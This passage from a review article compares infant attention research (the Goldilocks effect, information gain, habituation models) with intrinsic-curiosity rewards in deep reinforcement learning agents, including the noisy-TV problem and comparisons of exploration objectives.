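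Kidd is also an author of all five experiments, so an independent test would be valuable. Black and Werker (2020), in *Infant looking-time preferences*, set out to extend the model to 120 infants who had listened to an artificial language. They predicted that infants who listened steadily and then began to look away had learned the words, and would afterwards prefer less predictable ones. They were still analyzing the data when they described the study.

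### The two arms are not equally strong

The left arm of the U, where infants look away from predictable events, is a form of habituation. The new claim is that infants also look away from very surprising events, which is the right arm, and calling the curve a U makes the evidence for this seem stronger than it is.

In the regression for the older children under the simple learner, the quadratic coefficient $\beta_2$ was 0.061 and the linear coefficient $\beta_1$ was −0.071, which tilts the U. Children were 1.14 times as likely to look away from an event one standard deviation more predictable than average as from an average event. For an event one standard deviation more surprising than average, the ratio was 0.99, which is almost no difference. Among surprising events, only those further from the average raised the chance of looking away above its level for an average event. The infants'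 three-box data tilt the same way under the simple learner, but not under the transitional one. In the monkeys, the statistical evidence was much stronger for the tendency to keep watching as surprisal rose than for the upturn in looking away at the highest surprisal.

These experiments mostly show that young children and monkeys lose interest in what they can predict. They also seem to lose interest in the rarest events, but that conclusion is based on a small part of the data.

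### Does each infant have a Goldilocks preference?

A U-shaped average could come from a mix of two kinds of infant. If half of them looked away only from predictable events and the other half only from surprising ones, the average would still be U-shaped, even though no single infant preferred moderately predictable events.

In *Rich analysis and rational models*, Piantadosi, Kidd and Aslin (2014) tested this by fitting a separate curve for each of 41 infants who had seen the three-box animations. Each curve could slope up, slope down, stay flat or form a U. Most were U-shaped, and only two were strongly lopsided.

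One infant provides too little data to estimate a curve reliably, so the analysis used a standard technique that assumes infants resemble one another and adjusts each curve towards the group. This could make two kinds of infant look like one. To check, Piantadosi and colleagues simulated 41 infants, about half of whom preferred predictable events and the rest surprising ones. The same analysis classified all but one correctly.

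The check is reassuring only about extreme preferences, because one extra bit of surprisal typically multiplied or divided the invented infants' chance of looking away by about 400. The method might not have separated two groups with milder preferences. The curves for individual real infants were also very uncertain, as Piantadosi and colleagues point out. The two-kinds explanation now looks unlikely, but the analysis can't reliably show what any one infant prefers.

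It also gave the ideal learner a memory that fades, which changed the estimate of what infants expect. An event $i$ places back counts as $(i+1)^{-\lambda}$ instead of 1. In the best fit, $\lambda$ was about 4 and $\alpha$ about 0.1. The last event then counts as 0.06 and the one before it as 0.01. After toy A and then toy B, this learner gives A a probability of 30 per cent, B 43 per cent and the unseen C 27 per cent.

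With these values, the probability assigned to toy A never rises above 48 per cent, even after an endless run of A, whereas in the original model it would approach 100 per cent. If the fitted values are roughly right, an infant's expectations in this task depend almost entirely on the last toy or two, and "too predictable" means little more than "the same toy again". Piantadosi and colleagues stress that the fit still shows learning, because infants who learned nothing would have produced flat curves. But this learning spans only a few seconds, so it differs greatly from that of the ideal learner originally used to measure the effect.

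### Novelty and familiarity as one curve

Kidd and colleagues propose that the U explains both preferences Hunter and Ames described. If two stimuli both lie on the left arm, the more surprising one is closer to the preferred value, so infants look longer at it and show a novelty preference. On the right arm, the less surprising one is closer, so infants show a familiarity preference.

If an infant's preference peaks at 1.25 bits of surprisal and falls off equally on either side, the infant will like stimuli at 0.5 bits and 2 bits equally. So if two stimuli both start at 2 bits and the infant repeatedly watches one of them, the infant will prefer that one until its surprisal falls to 0.5 bits, and will prefer the other after that.

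This model adds units of measurement to optimal-level theory. That is an advance, because a psychologist could say beforehand where two sequences lie on the curve, and so which one infants should prefer. But most habituation experiments use pictures, and a picture has no surprisal under this model until someone decides what counts as an event and which other events were possible. Kidd and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on sounds that the model may not extend to static images.

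The evidence from pictures doesn't favour the account so far. When Raz and colleagues shortened familiarisation, they found no familiarity preference after any amount of exposure. The account could still be right if their animated animals were simple enough to start on the predictable side of the U-shaped curve, but nobody measured that, and Hunter and Ames's model was so hard to test because it allowed the same kind of explanation.

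### Why infants might leave surprising events

According to Kidd and colleagues, infants look away from very surprising events because these are likely to be unlearnable or would take too much effort to store. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (2025) describes how a child drawn only to the most surprising things could get stuck on something random, like the pattern of raindrops. Looking away from very surprising events would then protect infants against the noisy-TV problem.

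The numbers don't support that reading very well. If the toy appears at random half the time, then after ten appearances and ten absences each outcome has a surprisal of 1 bit, close to the preferred 1.25. An infant who followed the curve would be about as likely to keep watching this random sequence as anything else in the experiment, although after a while she has nothing left to learn from it. Choosing at random among three sounds gives 1.58 bits, which is also close to the lowest point of the graph for sounds.

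The events on the far right arm come from a different kind of sequence, a very simple one with a single exception. With one box, an event reaches 3.58 bits only if the toy appears ten times in a row and is then missing. So the infants who looked away from high surprisal were mostly leaving predictable sequences when something unusual happened, and calling these sequences too complex is misleading. A 2011 study by Gerken, Balcomb and Minton gives better evidence that infants avoid the unlearnable. It compared learnable and unlearnable language patterns directly and found that infants attended more to the learnable ones.

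Infants could look away from very surprising events for other reasons. Kidd and colleagues suggest that a low-level perceptual filter, involving no judgement about learning, might discard observations so unlikely that they are probably mistakes. They also mention that neurons often respond most to moderate stimulation. An infant who has watched ten identical events may already be close to looking away, and any change might be enough to break her gaze. The regression controls for how long infants usually watch, but not for how bored a particular infant has become with a particular sequence.

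The finding that infants look away from very surprising events also seems to conflict with many studies in which infants look longer at events that break their expectations. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2024) treats looking longer at an improbable outcome as infants' baseline tendency. A ball that hangs in the air should have a higher surprisal than an empty box, yet infants keep looking at it.

Timing may account for the difference. In those experiments the strange outcome usually stays in view, so an infant can keep examining it. In the Goldilocks experiments, the box closes within two seconds and the next event begins. The kind of expectation also differs, since infants already know how objects fall before they enter the laboratory but learn a cartoon box's pattern in a few seconds. Either explanation would mean that surprisal alone does not determine whether infants keep looking or look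 away.

### A curve without a decision

Raz and colleagues object that the Goldilocks model relates surprisal to looking without describing how an infant decides whether to keep looking. Its ideal learner takes in each event perfectly and at once, so it has no reason to look at one picture for 20 seconds, and the model can't explain ordinary habituation. In their own model, the infant decides based on expected information gain, the main rival explanation of infants' looking.

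An engineer could turn the curve into an intrinsic reward but, without such a rule, would have to set the preferred value by hand, as Saunders and Gero did for their picture-making agents. That value was 1.25 bits for one box and seemed to be nearer 2 for sounds, so an engineer couldn't copy a single constant from infants.

These infants saw only one animation at a time, so they never chose between a new one and a familiar one. The alternative was whatever else was in the room, such as their own feet or a parent. When an infant looked away, it showed that the animation had stopped holding her attention, but not that she wanted something less surprising or would have chosen a predictable animation over a surprising one if both had been in view.

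## 2017–2026: Curiosity in deep networks compared with infants

The infants in the Goldilocks experiments could only keep watching or look away, whereas an artificial agent can go somewhere else. Where it goes depends on how its designers calculate its intrinsic reward. Early curious machines received only a few sensor readings. By 2017, deep networks, which pass an image through many layers of adjustable weights, could learn to play video games from the screen alone, and researchers began to give them intrinsic rewards as well.

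Prediction error is a much worse reward when an agent has to predict images. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will be, so its error in predicting the pixels stays high and it keeps watching. A reward for learning progress should avoid this, but Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to measure progress in such a system, so they changed what the agent has to predict.

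### Error in features the agent can influence

Their agent contains three networks besides the one that chooses actions. An encoder turns each image $s_t$ into a list of 288 numbers, its features $\phi(s_t)$. An inverse model receives the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts the encoder to make this guess more accurate, so the encoder keeps whatever the agent's actions change and has no reason to keep the leaves. A forward model then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its error is the reward:

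$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat\phi$ is the prediction and $\eta$ sets the size of the reward. With no other reward, the agent crossed a large part of the first level of the video game *Super Mario Bros.*

Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include things that can affect the agent even if it can't control them, such as a car that someone else is driving, but the training doesn't guarantee this. The car's position reveals little about the agent's last action, so the encoder may drop it along with the leaves. Infants clearly differ from this agent, since an infant in a habituation experiment studies a picture for several seconds even though it responds only to where she looks.

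### The maze with a television

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents scored higher than an agent acting at random in 75 per cent of the Atari games when they predicted features from an inverse model, and in 70 per cent when they predicted features from an encoder with fixed random weights. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly in every environment.

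The researchers then tested the noisy-TV problem in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward for reaching the room furthest from the start. Agents that received only this reward never found it. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Next, the researchers put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel.

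The television drastically slowed learning, but in some runs that went on long enough, the agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. The effect was weaker than in the thought experiment, perhaps because these agents also had a reward at the end of the maze.

The television slowed the agents even when they used features from an inverse model, which were supposed to filter out noise. The channel changed only when the agent pressed the button, so the encoder had to register changes of picture as good evidence of the agent's last action. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) likens the extra action to a remote control. Inverse-model features therefore protect an agent only from noise that it can't trigger.

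One way to avoid this is to measure novelty by distance. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), agents in a maze could fire a gun, which changed what they saw without moving them. The paper's method counts an observation as new only if it would take many steps to reach from those already in memory. The view after firing is one step from the view before, so the agent gets no reward for firing.

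### Error in predicting a random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed chance from the prediction problem altogether. They gave a network $f$ random weights and never trained it. A second network, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce the first network's output for each image the agent sees, and the reward is the remaining error:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

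The output of $f$ is meaningless but always the same for a given image. The second network predicts this output well for images like those it has trained on and badly for others, so its error measures how unfamiliar an image is.

In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, players must go a long time between rewards while collecting keys and avoiding hazards. An agent that combined this reward with the game score averaged 8,152 points, against 4,753 for an average human player. An agent with the score alone averaged 2,497, and one that combined the score with a reward for failing to predict the next image averaged 400. This last agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent could not predict whether its next step would take it through. Nobody had designed this trap, whereas the earlier study found none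 in its games and had to build one.

Once the random-network agent had collected all the points it had learned to get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser beams. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach and so were rare in the agent's experience.

This reward depends only on the current image. An agent watching coin flips soon gets used to both faces and stops watching, as it should. But it would also stop watching a pattern such as 0, 0, 1, 1 once it had seen both digits a few times, whether or not it had learned their order. And a screen of white noise never shows the same image twice, so it may stay novel for a very long time.

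### Disagreement and progress

In 2019 Pathak and two colleagues proposed training several predictors at once and rewarding the agent when they disagree. If predictor $k$ out of $K$ expects the features $\hat\phi_k$, and $\bar\phi$ is the average of their predictions, the reward is the variance:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat\phi_k - \bar\phi \rVert^2$$

Suppose five predictors, each trained on a different small sample of coin flips, give heads probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The variance of these predictions is 0.02. After thousands of flips, all five predict about 0.5, so the variance is close to zero and the agent leaves the coin, even though each predictor still has a squared error of about 0.25 on every flip. The predictions can also agree because all the predictors are too limited to learn a difficult rule, in which case the agent leaves something that a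 better model could have learned.

Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, returned to learning progress. The difficulty had been to compare past and present errors fairly. Their method keeps an old copy of the model, which slowly follows the current one, and tests both on the same observation:

$$r_t = L(\theta_{\text{old}}) - L(\theta_{\text{new}}), \qquad \theta_{\text{old}} \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

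With $\gamma$ at 0.9995, the old copy trails the current model by roughly 2,000 updates. Because both models predict the same observation, the agent can't gain reward merely by switching from a hard activity to an easy one, as it could with the simplest measures of progress.

The experiment imitates an infant on a playground bench. She soon tires of a ball that doesn't move and a merry-go-round that only goes in circles, watches the rustling leaves for a while, and settles on her parent's face. The agent sat in the middle of a virtual room and could only turn. There were plain spheres in the four corners, and it could see only one corner at a time. Some spheres stayed still, moved back and forth or wandered at random. Others behaved like animals or people. For example, one chased another, and one played peekaboo, hiding when the agent stared at it and coming out when the agent looked away.

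The agent rewarded for progress gave most attention to behaviour that was complex but learnable. In rooms with a randomly moving sphere, it learned all eight animal-like behaviours better than the agents with other rewards, while the random-network agent fixated on that sphere. The spheres had no faces, so the preference can't have come from a built-in interest in faces. Kim and colleagues suggest that infants' interest in living things could also come from seeking progress. The experiment shows that this is possible, but it did not include infants.

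An objective can reward noise even when its name suggests otherwise. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) placed agents in a grid with deadly lava and patches of ice, where they slipped at random. An agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most, but it kept returning to the ice to predict its slides, and often slid into the lava. Another agent was rewarded for the divergence between its beliefs about its current state before and after seeing an image. For a fair coin, this reward is 1 bit at every flip, however many flips the agent has seen, because it measures what the agent learns about that flip rather than about the coin. Two agents were instead rewarded for having control over what happens next, and the simpler one never left its starting position.

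### A network that chooses its own pictures

Engineers designed most of these rewards to solve tasks. In *Curiosity‐based learning in infants*, Twomey and Westermann (2017) instead tried to explain infant behavior. They argued that curiosity needs no separate reward because it is already part of the rule that changes a network's weights.

They began with an experiment by Mather and Plunkett (2011), who showed 48 ten-month-olds eight drawings of imaginary animals that differed in their necks, legs, ears and tails. All the infants saw the same drawings, but in different orders. Infants who saw very different animals in succession later looked longer at an animal with extreme features than at an average one, which suggests that they had learned what the animals had in common. Those who saw similar animals in succession showed no preference.

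Twomey and Westermann's network receives the four features of a drawing and learns to reproduce them. If a feature has the value $i$ and the network's output is $o$, both between 0 and 1, the change in a weight is

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(i-o)\,o(1-o)$$

The factor $(i-o)$ is the error. The factor $o(1-o)$, which they call plasticity, is the slope of the function that produces the output. It is largest when the output is 0.5 and close to zero when the output is near 0 or 1. The table shows what happens when the correct value is 1.

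| Output | Error | Plasticity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The network changes little when its output is almost right, because the error is small, or when its output is completely wrong, because its plasticity is low. If the correct output is 1, the product of error and plasticity is $o(1-o)^2$. This is largest at an output of one third, where its derivative, $(1-o)(1-3o)$, is zero, so learning is fastest when the error is two thirds. A network that picks the stimulus that will change its weights most therefore selects intermediate novelty, somewhat towards the high end.

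Twomey and Westermann let the network choose the order of the eight drawings by this rule, and compared the rule with three others over 24 runs each. They measured learning by the share of the network's test error that fell on animals with extreme features. A share of 0.5 would mean the network had learned no category.

| How the network chose the next drawing | Share of error on extreme animals |
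|---|---|
| Largest product of error and plasticity | 0.97 |
| Least like the current drawing | 0.91 |
| Largest error | 0.77 |
| Largest plasticity | 0.75 |

Curiosity did much better than seeking error, though an order the researchers arranged in advance to be as varied as possible did slightly better still, at 0.99. In 18 of the 24 runs, the curious network went from the first drawing to the one least like it, then to the most similar one left, then to one in between, and from then on to the least similar. Twomey and Westermann predict that infants who explore freely will also alternate between very similar and very different things.

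The preference for intermediate novelty, however, depends on training the network to lower its squared error, which is what produces the plasticity factor. If the network lowered surprisal instead, as most modern predictors do, the factor would cancel and the change would be proportional to the error alone. The network would then learn most from whatever it got most wrong, and the same selection rule would no longer favor intermediate novelty.

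The claim that curiosity needs no separate reward is also too strong. The weight-update rule changes the network after each drawing but doesn't select the next one. Twomey and Westermann added a selection step that serves the same purpose as a reward. In this step, the network processes every remaining drawing without learning from any of them, then selects the one that would change the network most.

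### Learning to play

Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, built an agent that could handle objects as well as look at them. It moved around a simulated room ten metres square and could push or twist any object that was in view and within two metres. Its world model learned to work out the agent's own actions from the images before and after them. A "self-model" learned to forecast how large the world model's errors would be over the next $T$ steps if the agent took a given action. The agent then favoured actions with a large forecast error $\sigma(a)$:

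$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\sigma(a)\right)$$

At first the agent mostly moved around, and the world model's error fell as it learned how the agent's movement changed the view. The error then rose again because the self-model had learned that objects were harder to predict than movement, and the agent began seeking them out. By the end it had an object within reach in about 61 per cent of frames. With two objects in the room and forecasts 40 steps ahead, it later gathered both and played with them together. An agent that forecast only 5 steps ahead never reached this stage. *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018), a shorter account of the work, reports that 20 steps weren't enough either.

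Playing also improved the agent's visual features. Using these features, a simple classifier correctly identified which of 16 kinds of object was in view 28.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.3 per cent using features learned from random actions.

The agent's progression from movement to one object and then two resembles an infant's, and Haber and colleagues call its steps "developmental milestones". They didn't compare the timing of these milestones with data from infants, and they describe the work as a proof of principle. They also left the noise problem open. If the agent presses an object straight into the floor, nothing moves however hard it presses, so the world model can't work out the force from the images. An agent that seeks out the model's errors could spend its time on actions like this that have no visible effect.

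### How the methods compare with infants

The next table shows how each reward should treat four kinds of input similar to Schmidhuber's and Oudeyer's test cases. Most entries in that table and the one after it are deduced from the formulas rather than measured in experiments.

| Source of reward | Constant | Learnable | Random | Too hard for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in action-related features | Leaves | Stays until learned, if its actions affect it | Ignores it, unless its actions set it off | Same as random |
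| Error on a random network | Leaves | Leaves once the images are familiar | Leaves a coin, may stay with white noise | Leaves once the images are familiar |
| Disagreement | Leaves | Stays until the models agree | Leaves | Leaves if the models all fail alike |
| Learning progress | Leaves | Stays until learned | Leaves | Leaves, and may miss the moment it becomes learnable |
| Size of weight change | Leaves | Stays until learned | Stays | Stays |
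| Forecast error about its own actions | Leaves | Stays until learned | Stays if its actions leave no trace | Stays |

The entry for weight change on random input assumes a network that predicts the next event. After many coin flips, the network's output settles near 0.5. The product of error and plasticity is then 0.125 on every flip, or 84 per cent of its maximum, so rewarding weight change is about as vulnerable to noise as rewarding error.

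| Source of reward | Habituation | Dishabituation | Familiarity phase | Inverted U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in action-related features | Only for things it affects | Only for things it affects | No | No |
| Error on a random network | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Disagreement | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, over how learnable the input is |
| Learning progress | Yes | If it expects progress from new things | If it expects progress from new things | Yes, over how learnable the input is |
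| Size of weight change | Yes | Yes | Only if its first guess is badly wrong | Yes, over the size of the error |
| Forecast error about its own actions | Yes | If it expects errors from new things | No | No |

Habituation and dishabituation do little to separate these methods, because almost any reward that shrinks with experience produces both. The familiarity phase separates them better. Suppose each showing of a picture removes 30 per cent of the model's remaining error, which starts at 1, and moves the old copy's predictions 10 per cent of the way towards the current model's. The progress reward at showing $n$ is then

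$$r_n = 1.35\,(0.9^n - 0.7^n)$$

It rises from 0.27 at the first showing to 0.57 at the fifth, then falls to 0.16 by the twentieth. If the agent has learned from earlier pictures to expect 0.27 from anything new, it will prefer the familiar picture until it has seen that picture 15 times, and will then prefer a new one, which is the shift that Hunter and Ames described. If it has no such expectation, it has no reason to try the new picture. *Autonomous visual exploration creates developmental change in familiarity and novelty seeking behaviors* explores another way this shift could arise, using a simulated infant that starts out seeking the familiar. In earlier versions of that model, the simulated infant began seeking novelty because it could form working memories quickly, which let it recognise an object and move on.

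The inverted U is harder to match than the table suggests. Agents rewarded for disagreement or progress stop watching a fair coin, whose flips carry 1 bit of surprisal, but Kidd and colleagues found that infants were least likely to look away at about 1.25 bits. The weight-change rule comes closer. If the network gave an event a probability $o$ and the event happened, the product of error and plasticity is again $o(1-o)^2$, which peaks at a probability of one third, or 1.58 bits. That lies between the infants' values for one box and for sounds. The match may be a coincidence, since the peak would disappear if the network were trained to minimize surprisal, but it suggests that the infants' curve could reflect how much each event changes them, whether or not there is anything lasting to learn.

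### Twenty-four rewards in the same learner

Most of these studies used different agents, so their rewards are hard to compare. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) puts 24 intrinsic objectives into one design. Nine reward curiosity, measured as error, uncertainty or progress. Four reward "entropy", meaning visits to states the agent has rarely seen. The other 11 reward "competency", the ability to bring about distinct outcomes reliably.

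Every agent used one of three versions of Dreamer, which learns a world model and trains its behaviour on sequences that the model generates. The versions differ in how they train the world model. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct the current observation, NE-Dreamer learns to predict an encoded version of the next one, and R2-Dreamer learns to match its internal state to an encoded version of the current one. The researchers prevented the intrinsic reward from training the world model directly, so the reward could affect the model only through the experience the agent collected.

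After the agent had explored, a separate controller learned a task inside the world model, and the researchers tested it without any practice in the real environment. In 25 tasks that involved moving simulated bodies, many of the objectives led to scores as good as those of an agent trained on the task itself. Craftax, a survival game in which a player gathers materials and makes tools, and many achievements depend on earlier ones, was much harder. After 5 million steps of exploration, the best agent reached 51 per cent of the score of an agent trained on the task. Plain prediction error did very well in Craftax, while many entropy and competency objectives did no better than random exploration.

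The researchers also let agents practise after exploring. After 500,000 steps of practice in Craftax, the best one scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to match it. The best agent explored using an objective called Never Give Up, which multiplies two measures of novelty. The first compares the current state with recent ones, and the second is the random-network error, which fades over the agent's whole lifetime. Keller and colleagues think the second measure helps in a game where progress depends on things done much earlier.

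They also averaged the benefit of exploring over nine combinations of environment, type of input and world model, as a percentage of the score of an agent trained on the task:

| Objective | Average gain from exploring first |
|---|---|
| Proto-RL (entropy) | 25.8 |
| Never Give Up | 23.8 |
| Error on a random network | 20.1 |
| Disagreement | 19.8 |
| Plain prediction error | 17.7 |
| Error in action-related features | 12.8 |

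Plain prediction error did better than the version with action-related features, which Pathak and colleagues had introduced to improve on it. Dreamer's world model already turns images into compact features, so a second set may add little.

Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity is the strongest family overall, especially with DreamerV3. Their summary somewhat exaggerates curiosity's advantage because they rank each family by its best four objectives, picked from the same results the summary displays. This excludes curiosity's five weakest objectives but none of entropy's, since entropy had only four. The best objective also changed with the environment, so no single objective was best throughout. In a simulated kitchen, no objective taught the agent to open a hinged cabinet.

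More practice in imagination didn't always help either. In Craftax, agents given 500,000 updates instead of 50,000 did no better in the untrained test and were significantly worse at learning from real practice afterwards. The controller had probably become committed to the parts of the game that the model had already learned.

### Does Craftax contain a noise trap?

The success of plain prediction error in Craftax may not contradict the television experiment, because Keller and colleagues didn't test their agents with added noise, and Craftax may have few places where an agent would get stuck.

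A trap has to stay unpredictable, give more reward than exploring elsewhere, and let the agent stay there with little effort or risk. Animals and monsters in Craftax add noise by moving partly at random, but a wandering cow changes only a small part of the picture, and a monster can end the game. The agent also keeps finding new terrain, materials and tools, which produce prediction errors too. The game has nothing like the button that changed the channel, which let the agent create a large surprise at any time.

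The agent's design only partly protects it from the noisy-TV problem. Dreamer's training encourages internal states that are easy to predict, which should remove some fine visual noise. But if a television switches unpredictably between distinct pictures, a model that reconstructs images has to record which one is on. The curiosity predictor couldn't predict the next picture, so its error would stay high. Researchers could test this by adding such a television to Craftax and comparing prediction error with disagreement and progress. The current result shows that prediction error can work well where distractions are weak, but it doesn't resolve the noisy-TV problem.

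### Where the drive comes from

Agents with these rewards learn to do much more than stare at new things. In the game *Breakout*, curious agents learned to keep the ball in play, because each broken brick made the pattern less familiar and losing sent them back to a wall they had seen many times. When a curious agent controlled both players in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that they broke the program running the game. A simulated ant with eight joints learned something like walking.

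Burda and colleagues attribute this partly to game design. Players who do well see new scenes, so a curious agent scores points without seeking them. In games where exploring has little to do with scoring, it can do worse than a random agent.

These behaviours are not evidence that learning to predict makes an agent curious. Haber and colleagues trained the same world model, with the same loss, in an agent that acted at random. This agent learned to predict its own movements just as well, but it had an object within reach in only 0.4 per cent of frames, compared with 61 per cent for the curious agent. The study by Keller and colleagues supports the same conclusion on a larger scale. In each comparison, the world model learned in the same way, and the agents explored differently because their designers gave them different rewards.

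Even when designers build in a drive, it can become a habit that works in new places. Agents trained on curiosity in one level of *Super Mario Bros.* explored the next level faster than agents that started there from scratch. But the curiosity reward stayed on in the new level, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have kept exploring without it.

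## 2020–2026: Does information gain explain infants' looking?

Since 2020, several teams have tested the idea that infants keep looking as long as they are learning. Information gain predicts better than surprisal how looking declines as a picture repeats and recovers when a new one appears. It does not predict that infants will look away from very surprising events, and it predicts a familiarity preference only with an added assumption about what the infant will see in the future.

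### A shape that moves around the screen

Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020), in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, showed 8-month-olds shapes whose locations were partly or fully predictable, and calculated how much each event would teach an ideal learner. A shape appeared in the centre of a screen for one second, vanished, and reappeared 0.75 seconds later in one of the screen's four quarters for 1.5 seconds. Each sequence repeated this up to 15 times with the same shape, ending early if the infant looked away for a second. In four of the 16 sequences, the shape always reappeared in the same quarter. In six it reappeared in one particular quarter 80 per cent of the time, and in the other six 60 per cent of the time.

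The team calculated three quantities for every trial. Surprise was the surprisal of the place where the shape reappeared, and predictability was how regular the sequence had been so far. Information gain was the KL divergence between the learner's predictions after the trial and before it.

When the shape always goes to the same place, surprisal and information gain fall together, so nobody could tell which one an infant was following. The less regular sequences separate them. If the shape goes to a different quarter on the second trial, a learner that started with equal odds has a surprisal of 2.3 bits and a gain of 0.07 bits. If the shape has gone to one quarter eight times and to each of the others twice after 14 trials, another move to one of the less frequent quarters has a surprisal of 2.6 bits but a gain of only 0.01 bits, because the learner already knew that this happens fairly often.

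Information gain was the strongest predictor of the infants' attention. They looked longer at the shape when a trial was informative, and tended to stop watching a sequence once they could learn little more from it. Surprise and predictability also predicted their attention, but less strongly.

*Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* later analysed infants from the first study together with others who had done the same task. Gain again predicted looking time (p = 0.002) and surprise did not (p = 0.37). Unlike in the original study, infants also looked longer when the sequence had been less predictable (p = 0.004), even after controlling for gain, so gain alone does not explain their looking. The infants had clearly learned something, because their eyes reached the shape 180 milliseconds sooner when it went to the quarter where it appeared most often.

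The result for surprise is weaker evidence against the Goldilocks effect than it may seem. The analysis tested whether looking time rises or falls steadily with surprisal. If infants look longest at intermediate surprisal, the rise and fall can cancel out, leaving a fitted straight line nearly flat.

Infants also seem to learn when in a sequence to expect useful information. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* fitted a model to 73 infants who had done this task. As the infants saw more sequences, they responded less to information from late trials, which were seldom very informative in this task. Their response to information from early trials did not change. The model allowed for a general loss of attention over the session, which makes tiredness a less likely explanation. But every infant saw the sequences in the same order, so differences between the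 earlier and later sequences could explain some of the change.

### Curiosity at eight months and IQ at three and a half

Infants differ in how closely their looking follows information gain. Eline de Boer and colleagues tested whether this difference predicts the children's intelligence about three years later. Of the 90 infants who had done the task, 60 provided usable data at both ages.

Sensitivity to information gain at 8 months accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in IQ at three and a half years (p = 0.006). Parents' education accounted for almost none, but it varied little, since nearly all the families had at least one parent with higher education.

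The researchers departed from their preregistered plan in three ways. They measured sensitivity through looking time instead of looking away, because their other work had shown looking time to be better for comparing individuals. They excluded one infant with an extreme score under a rule that was not in the plan. They also replaced the planned straight-line model with a flexible curve. They report making these decisions before the analysis and include the result of the planned model, which showed no relation (p = 0.27).

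The result therefore depends on the curve. IQ rose with sensitivity only among the most sensitive third of the infants, a group of 20. The researchers suggest that strong curiosity helps a child while weak curiosity does no harm. That is possible, but a flexible curve can also fit chance variation in a small sample. A simpler exponential curve explained only 10 per cent of the variation. Each infant had also watched only about seven sequences of eight trials, which is little data for estimating a personal trait. The finding needs a replication that specifies the curve in advance.

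The same research group also found that infants who habituated quickly tended to process information faster, but were not more sensitive to information gain. In habituation experiments, a baby who soon loses interest in a picture may therefore have finished processing it sooner.

### When a B follows four As

Information gain and the Goldilocks effect make different predictions about exceptions. Suppose a box can show A or B, and an ideal learner starts with one imaginary observation of each, as in Kidd and colleagues' model. The table gives the surprisal of the next event and how much that event changes the learner's beliefs about how often A occurs.

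| Seen so far | Next event | Surprisal (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four As | A | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Four As | B | 2.58 | 0.49 |
| Ten As | A | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Ten As | B | 3.58 | 0.55 |
| Ten As and ten Bs, mixed | A | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Both accounts predict that the infant will lose interest if A keeps appearing, but their predictions differ for the B. Its information gain is more than 20 times that of another A, so an infant who watches to gain information should keep watching. According to the Goldilocks curve, however, she becomes more likely to look away as surprisal rises above her preferred level.

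They also disagree about the random mixture, which should hold an infant who follows the curve but not one who stays for information.

The size of these gains depends on the measure. Poli and colleagues used one that compares predictions. With two possible events, it gives 0.06 bits for a B after four As and 0.003 bits for another A. By their measure, a B is less informative after ten As than after four, while by the measure in the table it is more informative. By both measures, a B is much more informative than another A.

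Perhaps an infant decides whether to keep looking by how much she expects to learn from the next event, rather than how much she learned from the last one. The expected gain is 0.094 bits after four As and a B, and 0.087 bits after five As. This tiny difference favours staying after the B, so neither kind of gain explains why a surprise would make an infant look away. The evidence that surprise has this effect is thin, but if it does, something else must be the cause, such as the perceptual filter that Kidd and colleagues proposed.

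An exception also shows how information gain can differ from learning progress. If the B was a fluke, it changes the learner's beliefs a great deal but makes its next prediction worse, because the probability it gives to A falls from 83 to 71 per cent. Studies of children have used "learning progress" to mean either an increase in performance or information gain. *Guiding Curiosity* (2026) distinguishes the two in young children playing freely with new toys.

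### A model in which seeing takes time

Raz and colleagues explain long looks at a single picture by making perception noisy. Their model, called RANCH (Rational Action, Noisy Choice for Habituation), works as follows:

1. A neural network that engineers had already trained to classify photographs converts the picture into a long list of numbers. The model reduces this list to three.
2. A simulated infant takes a glimpse, which supplies those three numbers with random errors added.
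3. It treats everything it sees in the session as examples of one concept, which has an unknown average and an unknown spread. After each glimpse it updates its beliefs about both.
4. It calculates how much one more glimpse would change those beliefs on average, which is the expected information gain.
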